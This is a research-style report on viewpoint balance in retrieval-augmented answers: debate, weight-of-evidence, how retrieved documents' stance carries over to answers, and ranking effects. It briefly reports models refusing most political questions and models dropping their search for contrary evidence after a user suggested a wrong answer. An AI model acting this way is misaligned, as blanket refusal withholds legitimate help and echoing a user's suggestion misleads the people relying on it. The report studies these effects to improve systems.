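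The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can quickly check one finished argument can settle the problems in the class NP. If two perfect debaters argue, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger and that includes working out who wins many board games. The full tree of possible arguments and replies may be too big for anyone to read, but the judge has to follow only one path through it, because each debater steers towards the weakest point in the other's case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends the theory with forms of debate in which an honest system needs only moderate computation to win, even against a dishonest one that uses vastly more.

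In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should hear objections from those who actually believe them, because a teacher who merely reports the opposing case won't do it justice. His argument is a reason to doubt that one writer, however well trained, can represent both sides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision maker who depends on informants with a stake in the outcome. As in the diamond-box story, the informants can leave things out but can't lie. They showed that, under certain conditions, even an unsophisticated decision maker will reach the right decision if the informants want opposite outcomes. The buyer of the box could therefore hire a second clever arguer to argue the other side.

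For the parent's question, a developer could give the draft answer to a second model and reward it for persuading a judge that the draft is wrong. This reward would give the second model a strong incentive to look for the six opposing documents, and nobody would have to decide beforehand how many of them the answer should use.

### Weigh the evidence

A system that aims for equal sides could still mislead readers if the evidence is lopsided. The best-known version of this complaint comes from research on journalism. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, examined how leading US newspapers covered climate change and argued that giving roughly equal attention to both sides had misrepresented what scientists knew about its human causes. Critics call this false balance, which means presenting two sides as evenly supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

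Reporters, like language models, often can't tell which side of a dispute is right. For such cases, Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, recommended in 2005 what she called weight-of-evidence reporting. A journalist who can't judge a scientific dispute can still find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, and tell readers that. The report still includes the weaker side, but indicates how weak it is. In *How to Balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (2020), the philosopher Mikkel Gerken similarly argues that reports of opposing scientific hypotheses should reflect how well justified each one is.

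Weighing evidence also differs from counting documents. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, pointed out in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's testimony if they would have repeated whatever the guru told them. If ten of the 14 documents in favour of a phone ban rely on a single study, they shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence.

AI developers have adopted part of this view. OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant should divide its attention among positions according to how widely accepted they are and how well the evidence supports them. When asked whether the Earth is flat, for example, the assistant should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists.

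### How far the views are compatible

Selecting, writing and debating happen at different stages, so a developer can combine them. Yang and colleagues, for example, use the quota and also warn the writing model that its documents may be imbalanced, instructing it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides. Agrawal and colleagues describe training writers as complementary to their own work, and they count a system as a failure if it finds diverse views but presents them as a consensus. Better selection also helps debaters, because they need documents too.

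Weighing the evidence is harder to combine with the other views, because it concerns what a balanced argument should aim for. A quota of two supporting and two opposing documents gives a weak position the same space as a strong one. Most of those who aim for equality between sides avoid the worst of this problem by applying that standard only to certain questions. Yang and colleagues restrict their quota to questions on which both sides have real supporting arguments. Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Zhao and colleagues count an equal split of answers as fair only because they wrote questions that favour neither answer, and they say an equal split is not a general requirement.

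Because of these limits, somebody has to decide which questions are contested. That can be awkward when a question mixes facts and values, as the parent's does. It involves whether bans improve exam results, on which the evidence might turn out to be lopsided, and also whether governments or head teachers should decide, which is largely a matter of values. The Model Spec has different rules for factual and moral questions, so a good answer might have to weigh the evidence in one paragraph and present each side equally in the next.

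### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about the strength of carry-over, which is how much the stance of an answer changes when the stance of the selected documents changes. If carry-over is strong, correcting the selection will correct most of the bias, and even a balanced writer can do little with five documents from one side. If it is weak, the model's own leaning would mainly determine the answer's stance, which would strengthen the case for training the writer. Zhao and colleagues predict the bias of the answers by adding up weighted contributions from each position, so their method depends on a fairly regular relationship between the stance of the documents and the stance of the answers.

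A diversity penalty marks down documents that resemble those already chosen. Agrawal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both doubt that this reliably brings in the other side, because documents can disagree in much the same words or agree in quite different ones. In the invented example with two-number embeddings, the study that favours a ban and the essay that opposes it have a cosine similarity of 56/65, or 0.86, so a diversity penalty would treat them as near-duplicates. If the penalty is unreliable, those who would correct the selection may still need stance labels.

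In a debate, the opponent may be unable to identify missing evidence. An opponent that receives the same five documents can attack the draft's reasoning and may raise objections learned in training, but it can't cite a study that neither system has found. Letting it run its own searches would help, unless the same source filters block both systems. Milgrom and Roberts's result assumes that the informants already have the relevant facts, but a debater that relies on a search engine may not find them.

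Even people who agree on the method disagree about the target. Yang and colleagues want a stance score near 0, while Agrawal and colleagues want opinions to appear in proportion to their prevalence, which they estimate from the collection. The quota's five documents score 0, but their Wasserstein distance from the parent's collection is 0.4, twice the distance for a set of four supporting documents and one opposing. Agrawal and colleagues would therefore prefer the four-to-one set, which Yang and colleagues would call skewed. Goldman's point about followers counts against both targets, because neither the number of sides nor the number of documents on each side measures how good the evidence is.

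## How far the retrieved documents decide the stance of the answer

To measure carry-over, researchers keep the questions and the writing model fixed, change the balance of the documents, and see how far the balance of the answers moves. Most of these experiments have used small models and multiple-choice questions. The documents' influence was usually large, but it ranged from almost none to nearly complete, depending on the model and the kind of question.

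### A straight line for one document

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, describe the relationship with a linear equation:

answer stance = s × retrieved stance + the model's own leaning + error

Each stance is an average over many questions and runs from −1 to +1. On the political questions, −1 means entirely liberal and +1 entirely conservative. The carry-over, s, is the share of a change in the documents' stance that passes to the answers, so 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The error term covers any other effect a retrieved document has on an answer, for instance because it is badly written or off topic.

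To test the equation, they needed retrievers with many leanings, so they trained 120 variants of a small retriever with 109 million parameters. Half favoured conservative documents to varying degrees, and the other half favoured documents about women. They then picked 20 of each kind, spread evenly across the range, and connected each to six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. In each of the resulting 240 systems, the model received one document per question.

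One question set had 145 test questions for which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer, such as a request for a famous athlete who broke several records. The other had 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. On the minimum wage, for example, the liberal answer was better living standards for low-paid workers and the conservative answer was lost jobs. In all six models, the lean of the answers changed roughly linearly with the lean of the documents. Carry-over was high on the gender questions for every model, but lower and much more varied on the political ones.

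The documents' influence varied widely between models. On the political questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.85 with no document and −0.50 with the original retriever. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.00 without a document and −0.02 with one. The retrieved documents scored −0.43, so Gemma's answers barely reflected their liberal slant. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

The documents given to Llama leaned liberal, as the model did, so without the error term the equation predicts a score below −0.85. The answers instead moved 0.35 towards the centre, so the error term has to account for at least that much. Perhaps any document on the topic displaces some of what the model would otherwise have drawn on. But Kim and colleagues also changed the instructions, telling the model to choose the best answer based on the document when there was one and asking only for the best answer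 when there wasn't. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the document from that of the instruction.

### What a neutral answer would require

Suppose that the parent's assistant leans against phone bans, with a leaning of −0.4, and that s is 0.5. Leaving out the error term, its answers will be neutral on average when

0 = 0.5 × retrieved stance − 0.4

For the answers to be balanced, the retrieved stance must be 0.4 / 0.5 = +0.8. With five documents, that means four supporting a ban and one neutral, so a parent who checked the sources would find none that opposed a ban. A balanced set of documents would leave the answers at −0.4.

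If s is only 0.3, the documents would have to score +1.33, which is impossible. Even five supporting documents would leave the answers at −0.1, so the developer would have to change the model or its instructions as well.

Kim and colleagues found that the retrievers that made answers neutral mostly leaned the opposite way from the language model. Their small retriever could offset the leaning of a model with 405 billion parameters. But when they separately tested Qwen 2 7B, no retriever could make its political answers neutral, because the model had a strong leaning of its own and the retriever's leaning carried over only weakly to its answers.

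The equation is less useful for predicting how lopsided the documents need to be, because the leaning that a model shows without documents can be a poor guide to its leaning with them. The published scores allow a rough check. For five of the models, Kim and colleagues give both the answer stance with the original retriever and the retrieved stance at which the answers became neutral. Assuming that the original retriever falls on the same line as its trained variants, these two points give an estimate of s and of the stance the answers would have with balanced documents:

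| Model | Answers with no document | Answers with original retriever (−0.43) | Retrieved stance that gave neutral answers | Estimated s | Estimated answers with balanced documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 | 0.9 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
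| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 | +0.02 |

With s at 0.6 and a leaning of −0.85, Llama 3.1 8B should have needed documents that scored +1.4 to give neutral answers, but +0.40 was enough. The largest Llama model leaned almost as far left without documents, yet nearly balanced documents made its answers neutral. When a model leans strongly in a test without search, the test may therefore overestimate how far it will lean when it writes from documents. For the parent's assistant, the leaning in the equation should be its stance when the documents are balanced.

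### Several documents and their order

Zhao and colleagues extend the equation to several documents by giving each position in the selected set its own weight:

answer stance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ + the model's own leaning + error

Here d₁ is the average stance of the documents in first position, w₁ is the influence of that position, and k is the number of documents. Suppose a model has no leaning of its own and its five weights are 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Four documents support a phone ban and one opposes it, so the set's stance score is +0.6 in any order. The equation gives 0.55 − 0.05 = +0.50 if the opposing document comes last and 0.35 − 0.25 = +0.10 if it comes first.

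To estimate real weights, Zhao and colleagues kept the documents of the two sides in separate collections and set the probability of drawing from each one at every position. They tested every combination of probabilities on a grid, 36 for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 200 political and 220 gender questions, each with two options. The researchers then used linear regression to calculate the weights.

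The weights differed between models. On political questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B relied most on the first documents, Mistral 7B on the first and last ones, and Qwen 2.5 7B on all of them fairly evenly. On gender questions, Qwen relied more on later documents. A developer who changes the writing model would therefore have to estimate the weights again. The influence of any one position fell as the number of documents grew.

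When the models received five documents on the gender questions, some positions had negative weights: a document about a woman in one of those positions made the models slightly less likely to choose the woman. This effect is an average over every possible combination of the other four documents, all of which the grid included. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents may interfere with one another, but they did not test this.

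They checked the equation by fitting it to four-fifths of the combinations and predicting the rest. The usual measure of accuracy, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 on the political questions. On the gender questions, it was at least 0.98 with two documents but fell to 0.40 for Gemma with five, possibly because Gemma refused to answer about half of those questions.

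A weighted sum like this assumes that a document has the same effect whatever the others say (additivity). *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) provides evidence against this. Models that started with one supporting and one opposing document needed more new evidence to change their answer than models that started with only their own prior view. Models also partly discounted repetition and were less likely to change their answer when the documents that confirmed it came first. So a fourth supporting document probably adds less than the first. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that additivity may not strictly hold and treat the equation as a first approximation.

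### Trading relevance for balance

Zhao and colleagues use the weights to choose documents. For each question, their method starts with the 20 most relevant candidates, labels each +1 or −1 for its side, and gives it an adjusted score for every position:

adjusted score = relevance − c × position weight × side

If the answers lean towards −1, a negative c gives documents from the +1 side a bonus, which is largest in the most influential positions. For each question, the method assigns documents to positions to maximise the total score. It repeats this for 81 values of c, predicts the imbalance each would produce over the whole question set, and keeps the most relevant selection with a predicted imbalance between −0.1 and 0.1. Where a position has a negative weight, the bonus goes to documents from the side the answers already lean towards, which is safe only if the estimated weight is right.

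Balancing the answers often reduced the documents' relevance only slightly. With five documents on political questions, Llama's measured imbalance went from −0.25 to +0.04 with almost no loss of relevance. Qwen leaned further left, and moving it from −0.42 to −0.04 lowered relevance to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the five most relevant of the 20 candidates and 0 means the five least relevant. For Gemma, the equation wrongly predicted that the most relevant documents would already give balanced answers, so the method changed little and the imbalance stayed at −0.13.

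The paper's abstract reports that the linear equation predicts the answers' imbalance on unseen configurations in 17 of 24 settings, where a setting is one model, one kind of question and one number of documents. The abstract does not define a successful prediction. In the results tables, the measured imbalance after optimisation is within 0.1 in exactly 17 settings, which may be the source of the abstract's figure.

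The limit of 0.1 applies to the average over all the questions, so a system could meet it with a one-sided answer for the right on gun control and another for the left on wages. The parent reads only one answer, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will be balanced.

### Accurate documents from one side

In the experiments described so far, the model had to pick an answer. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, had models write answers to 452 open-ended questions, using a collection of Wikipedia pages to which they had added accurate but one-sided documents. The models were Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the models to think critically about what they read.

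When nearly all of the five retrieved documents were ones Wu and Saxena had added, all three models' answers moved in the documents' direction. The reported shifts were as high as 203% for the DeepSeek model and 201% for GPT-4.1, but these are percentages of a small baseline. Wu and Saxena score bias from a text's embedding, and before they added any documents, the DeepSeek model's answers were on average 0.060 from zero on that scale. A 203% shift is therefore about 0.12. This scale is different from the stance score, and the percentage doesn't show whether a reader would notice the shift.

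Comparing the answers with the documents is more informative. With ten documents added per question, the retrieved sets moved by 0.11 in one direction and 0.16 in the other, and the DeepSeek model's answers moved by 0.08 and 0.12. This suggests that about 70 to 80% of the documents' shift carried over to the answers. Some of this movement is probably noise, because Wu and Saxena averaged the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so random differences between answers don't cancel out. With one document added in the first direction, the answers seemed to move further (0.040) than the retrieved sets (0.025).

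GPT-4.1 was less sensitive than the smaller models to a single added document. Its answers shifted by 36% to 40% of its baseline, compared with 79% to 100% for Llama. With five or ten added documents, this advantage mostly disappeared. A capable model may be able to discount one biased source among several, but it can do little to correct for the bias when all its sources lean the same way.

Automated fact-checking did not separate the added, one-sided documents from the ordinary ones. The checker compared each sentence with Wikipedia and found too little information to judge about 70% of the sentences in both groups. Of the sentences it could judge, it marked 63% as supported in the ordinary documents and 73% to 79% in the one-sided ones, so a filter built on it would have favoured the one-sided documents. It also rejected more than a third of the sentences it could judge in ordinary Wikipedia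 pages, which suggests that it isn't very reliable.

Yang and colleagues found that free-form answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models also shifted towards the side with more documents. The models were recent when tested but are no longer current.

Answers can still include slanted material when the selected documents are politically balanced. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning news article on each of 1,907 questions. They divided the content into single facts and marked those that only one side reported and that might sway a reader. Llama 2 7B reproduced 55% of the slanted facts from the left-leaning articles, 57% from the centrist ones and 60% from the right-leaning ones. Each of the four models they first compared reproduced slanted facts from the right-leaning articles slightly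 more often than those from the centrist ones, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Newer and larger models did no better. Qwen3 32B, released in 2025, included 51% of the left's slanted facts in its answers and 65% of the centre's, a gap larger than the margins of error. In both model families that Lai and colleagues tested, increasing the size from about 8 billion parameters to about 70 billion raised the share of slanted facts for every side. Telling a model to be neutral mostly made its answers shorter. In Qwen2 7B, this instruction reduced slanted facts from 10% to 7% of the answers' content, but the answers also covered less of the other facts, 43% instead of 54%.

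### When models discount what they read

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two web paragraphs with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which one the model's yes or no agreed with. Every model except GPT-4 agreed more often with paragraphs closer to the wording of the question. Just adding a line that named the question made agreement more likely. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to trust, made no difference or made agreement slightly less likely. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, also found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 favoured passages close to the question. On factual questions, a passage's accuracy mattered more than whether the model had written it.

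If current models share this preference, relevance affects the answer twice, first when documents are ranked and again when the model writes. A parent who asks whether phone bans improve concentration may get an answer that favours the side whose documents use the word "concentration".

The models that Wan and colleagues tested were given no web addresses or dates, so they had little to judge a source by. Later experiments supplied such information. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that when documents conflict, models consistently favor sources with a reputation for credibility. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than the evidence marked as more reliable, though the pattern differed between models. A search assistant that gives its model the date and publisher of each page might therefore produce a differently balanced answer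 from one that gives only the text, even with the same five pages.

Models also sometimes stick to what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile two well-known results. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Longpre's group only swapped a name in an existing passage, whereas Xie's group used fluent passages that argued for the other answer. The paper also cites a study with 50 to 100 passages per question, in which models answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. One-sided documents from the open web are usually fluent and plausible, so they are more like Xie's passages than Longpre's.

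Newer models can be just as easy to sway. According to the same paper, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should have answered from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also received a plausible text that contradicted the right answer. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data, some of it deliberately false, into prose. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the prose scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data was false, so disbelief had little effect. The effect was three to four times as large with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge.

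Models' resistance to conflicting evidence is clearer in their confidence than in their answers. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but the change was not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o, when asked to state its confidence in words, became both less confident and less accurate, as a reader who took the evidence at face value would.

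Most of this evidence of resistance comes from questions with a known answer, where a model is right to ignore a false document. A question such as whether schools should ban phones has no known answer for a model to have learned, so the documents could well have more influence on its stance. But political documents had almost no effect on Gemma 2 27B, so this isn't certain.

### Measuring carry-over in written arguments

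Forced choices can exaggerate carry-over. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.07 on the gender questions without documents and −0.80 with one document, exactly the score of the retrieved documents. But those documents were biographies, and a biography of Plato nearly settles a choice between Plato and another philosopher. An essay on school phones doesn't settle the parent's question in that way.

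Forced-choice tests can also hide a model's leaning if they score refusals as neutral. Zhao and colleagues count refusals as 0, so Gemma 2 9B, which refused 89% of the 200 political questions when given no documents, scored a near-neutral −0.10. By those figures, it answered 22 questions and chose the liberal option in 21.

The free-form experiments avoid these problems but have others. Yang and colleagues always supplied documents and told their models to use only those, so the shifts in stance they measured partly reflect how closely the models followed that instruction and can't reveal a model's own leaning. Lai and colleagues always supplied one article from each side, so they couldn't observe the effect of changing the balance.

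A better experiment would have the same model write about each question first with no documents, then with five documents that describe the topic without taking a side. The difference between those answers would measure how far the presence of documents alone displaces the model's own leaning, which Kim and colleagues' equation leaves in the error term. The researchers would then vary the set in steps from five opposing documents to five supporting ones, matching them for length, quality and relevance and rotating their order. The carry-over would be the slope of the answers' stance against the documents' stance.

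The instructions would have to stay the same throughout, apart from a planned comparison between "use only these documents" and "use anything you know". Half of the questions should ask whether schools should ban phones and half whether they should allow them, in case the model tends to say yes. The researchers could also ask about invented policies in invented towns, since the model is unlikely to have learned a view on them in training. Any slant in those answers would have to come mostly from the documents or from the model's general attitudes.

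A single label for each answer would leave out too much of what the model argued. Suppose a model received five documents in favour of a ban and recommended the ban, but also raised two objections that none of the documents mentioned. It would score +1 in a forced choice, the same as a model that raised no objections. The researchers should break each answer into separate arguments and record which side each one supports and whether it appears in the documents. Arguments found in none of the documents would show what the model contributed. At least two judge models should do the labelling, with people checking a sample, because changing the judge can triple the size of an effect.

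## How ranking by relevance drops viewpoints without anyone intending it

A model's answers often follow the stance of its documents, so a one-sided selection can give the parent a one-sided answer even if nobody who built the system favoured a side. Of the 20 documents on the parent's question, 14 support a phone ban and six oppose it. A random draw of five would include none of the opposing documents about 13% of the time. Ranking by relevance can exclude all six far more often. It doesn't use stance, but it gives higher scores to particular words, repeated texts and a polished style, any of which may be more common on one side.

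### Similarity registers topic better than stance

In the example with two-number embeddings, a study in favour of a ban and an essay against it were almost equally similar to the question. Real embedding models also have trouble separating the two sides, even when the query names the side to look for. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) added an instruction such as "Find arguments supporting" to a claim and searched a collection of arguments for and against many claims. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of their three models, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. If each claim had as many arguments for it as against it, a retriever that ignored the instruction would pick the wrong side about half the time.

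To find out which words in the query affected the model most, the researchers removed one word at a time and measured how much the cosine similarity changed. The words of the claim accounted for about 75% of the total change. For arguments on the wrong side, removing a word like "supporting" changed the similarity by only 0.036 on average. Adding a reranker barely helped, leaving 38.5% of the arguments on the wrong side.

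Negation causes similar problems. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of a headline about a polar bear study that could help fight obesity. An embedding model should place a paraphrase of the headline much closer to it than a negation of the headline, but most of the general-purpose models compared did not.

Training can correct much of this. After Sparacino and colleagues trained the Qwen model on pairs of opposed arguments, its stance errors fell to 2%. But the model became worse at matching the topic, and on one test set the share of arguments that took the requested side but on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training examples, including arguments rewritten to take the opposite side, reduced this problem in the stronger models. Passing the trained model's results through the ordinary reranker brought stance errors back up to 35.3%,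 so a developer who retrains only the retriever may lose most of the benefit during reranking.

### The wording of the query

Ranking that ignores stance can still favour one side because of how the query is worded, since people who disagree tend to write about different things. Suppose the assistant turns the parent's question into "school phone ban exam results", and this moves the query's embedding from (3, 4) to (1, 1). The similarity of the study, which reports better exam results, rises from 0.96 to 0.99, while that of the head teacher's essay falls from 0.97 to 0.92. The essay was slightly ahead of the study and is now well behind it.

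Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested this by searching Wikipedia with statements that took a side, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", instead of questions. Every retriever shifted towards documents that agreed with the statement. When a search with an ordinary question found only one side, it was usually the side that answered yes. This could be because a yes-or-no question contains much the same words as the statement that answers it yes, but the collections may also have held more documents on that side.

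The user's wording can also affect the answer after retrieval. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions correctly most often when the question presupposed the right answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed the wrong one. The experiment measured the answers, not the retrieved documents, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the search.

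When a model writes its own search queries, a user's passing suggestion can make the search one-sided. Xiao and Yu found that GPT-5.6 Luna largely stopped finding contrary documents when the user suggested a wrong answer. A related model, Sol, did much the same even though the user had asked it to check the suggestion. The share of Sol's runs that found any contrary document fell by 41 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 42. Luna's queries repeated the suggested name more often, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words, so the results favoured documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether the model preferred confirming evidence or merely repeated the user's words. Three of the Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, found contrary documents as often with the suggestion as without it and lost no detectable accuracy, so letting a model write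 the queries doesn't always cause this problem.

Telling models to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis had mixed effects. Luna and Sol found or opened contrary documents more often and became more accurate. MiniMax M2.5 also opened them more often, by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

*Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) reports that several methods of rewriting queries reduced retrievers' bias towards literal word matches by 39% on average. Some of these methods have a model write an imaginary answer and then search for documents that resemble it. These answers tended to repeat the query's terms. If one of them argued for a phone ban, the search would probably favour documents that did the same.

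### Copies and machine-written pages

A retriever scores each document separately, so an exact copy gets the same score as the original. If an article in favour of the ban ranks first and four other websites republish it, the five versions could fill the selected set. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that working collections often contain identical passages under different identifiers, and that a standard search returns several of them.

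These copies add little information. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small models about fictional events, so the answers had to come from the documents. Adding copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve accuracy, while adding different kinds of documents, such as a news report and a blog post, improved it by 17% to 47%. Copies may still sway a model on a contested question. Ross and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating one source word for word influenced models as strongly as real agreement among several sources.

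Some retrievers also favour text written by language models. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels tended to rank the machine-written versions higher on every collection, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. On Touché-2020, a collection of debate arguments, machine-written versions made up 58% to 62% of the top five results, weighted by rank. General-purpose embedding models showed no consistent preference. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found no consistent preference in retrievers that match keywords either.

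Huang and colleagues trace the preference for machine-written text to the training data. Passages people had labelled relevant were on average more fluent and predictable than the rest, so a retriever can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance and rank machine-written text higher, since it shares those traits. When they trained three other retrievers on the same kind of labels, all three shifted towards favouring machine-written text.

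This affects balance only if the machine-written pages lean to one side. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated one way this could happen. They took ten pages that Google had returned for each of 1,000 questions and had a small model combine random selections of them into new articles optimised for search. When these articles made up half of the pool, they filled 68% of the top ten places with a keyword ranker and 76% with a language model ranker. Accuracy stayed at around 70%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change. The questions were factual and the researchers did not measure stance, but articles assembled from the top results would presumably repeat whatever majority view those results contained.

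Machine-written pages already reach users. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

### How five places magnify a small advantage

Any of these causes could give supporting documents slightly higher scores. Suppose they add 0.02 to the cosine similarity of every document that supports a phone ban. These are the seven documents with the highest scores, and the other 13 all score below 0.80:

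| Document | Similarity without the bonus | Rank | Similarity with the bonus | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting 1 | 0.850 | 1 | 0.870 | 1 |
| Opposing 1 | 0.845 | 2 | 0.845 | 6 |
| Supporting 2 | 0.842 | 3 | 0.862 | 2 |
| Supporting 3 | 0.838 | 4 | 0.858 | 3 |
| Opposing 2 | 0.836 | 5 | 0.836 | 7 |
| Supporting 4 | 0.832 | 6 | 0.852 | 4 |
| Supporting 5 | 0.828 | 7 | 0.848 | 5 |

The bonus raises the stance score of the top five documents from +0.2 to +1. The model then receives no opposing documents, though the highest-ranked one missed fifth place by only 0.003.

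These scores are invented to show the effect, but a more general calculation gives a similar result. Fill the places one at a time, and let each remaining supporting document be w times as likely as each remaining opposing one to take the next place. The chance that all five support the ban is then

P = 14w/(14w + 6) × 13w/(13w + 6) × 12w/(12w + 6) × 11w/(11w + 6) × 10w/(10w + 6)

With w = 1, the formula gives the chance under a random draw, 2,002 in 15,504. In the standard model of noisy rankings that uses this formula, w = 2 is equivalent to a score bonus of about half a standard deviation of the random variation.

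| Advantage of a supporting document (w) | Chance of no opposing document in five places | Chance of none in ten places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 46% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 67% | 33% |

Increasing the number of places from five to ten helps a lot when the advantage is small, but much less when it is large. With 15 places, at least one opposing document must be included, because only 14 documents support the ban.

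### The BERDS benchmark

Chen and Choi measured how often real retrievers find every side. Their benchmark, BERDS, has 3,208 questions drawn from the debate website Kialo, US opinion surveys, and Arguana, a dataset of arguments and counterarguments. Each question comes with a list of perspectives, 2.3 on average and usually one for and one against. They called their measure of coverage MRecall:

MRecall@k = share of questions for which the top k documents cover every listed perspective

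(If a question has more than k perspectives, covering k of them is enough.) A language model with 7 billion parameters judged whether each 100-word passage contained a perspective. The retrievers searched Wikipedia, a web snapshot called Sphere with 906 million passages, or the text of up to 100 pages that Google returned for the question. With five documents, they covered every perspective for these shares of the questions:

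| Retriever | Wikipedia | Sphere | Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 8.2% | 24.7% | 21.6% |
| DPR (trained on factual questions and Wikipedia) | 6.2% | 3.9% | not reported |
| Contriever (general embedding model) | 14.4% | 30.6% | 26.4% |
| TART (rescores Contriever's results, following an instruction) | 15.4% | 36.0% | 27.6% |
| NV-Embed-v2 (leading embedding model of late 2024) | 17.9% | 39.5% | 35.4% |

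The best combination therefore missed at least one perspective on about 60% of the questions. It was much better at finding a single perspective, since its first document contained one 71% of the time.

Each Arguana question has two sides, so the search results can be roughly compared with chance. When NV-Embed-v2 searched Sphere for these questions, an average of 70% of its top five documents contained one of the two perspectives. If each of those documents had been equally likely to take either side, the top five would have covered both sides for about 77% of the questions. With a 70-to-30 split, as in the parent's collection, they would have done so for about 66%. They actually covered both sides for 44%. Some of the shortfall probably comes from questions on which few documents took any side, which the 70% average hides, but it is also consistent with a ranking that tends to group documents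 from the same side.

Retrieving more documents raised coverage, as in the calculation for the parent's collection. Contriever's coverage on Sphere rose from 30.6% with five documents to 45.7% with ten and 83.1% with 100. The last figure is probably too high, because the judging model's published accuracy implies that it wrongly found a perspective in about 7% of the passages that lacked it, and 100 passages give it many chances to make that mistake.

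### When ranking does reflect the collection

If relevance scores have nothing to do with stance, relevance ranking reflects, on average, what people have written. When most documents support phone bans, most of the selected set should too. Over many searches, the selected sets would have the same average stance score as the collection, which is +0.4 for the parent's question. But a parent who searches once could still be among the 13% who see no opposing document.

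Ranking can't surface a viewpoint whose sources are missing before ranking begins. Chen and Choi checked for such gaps by pooling the top 100 documents from four retrievers. On Wikipedia, even the pool covered every perspective for only 63% of the questions, so for many of the rest no ranking could have helped. On Sphere, the pool covered every perspective for 89% of the questions, while the best retriever's top five documents did so for 39.5%. Even if the judging model's mistakes inflated the 89%, the missing perspective was often in the collection but ranked too low to reach the writing model.

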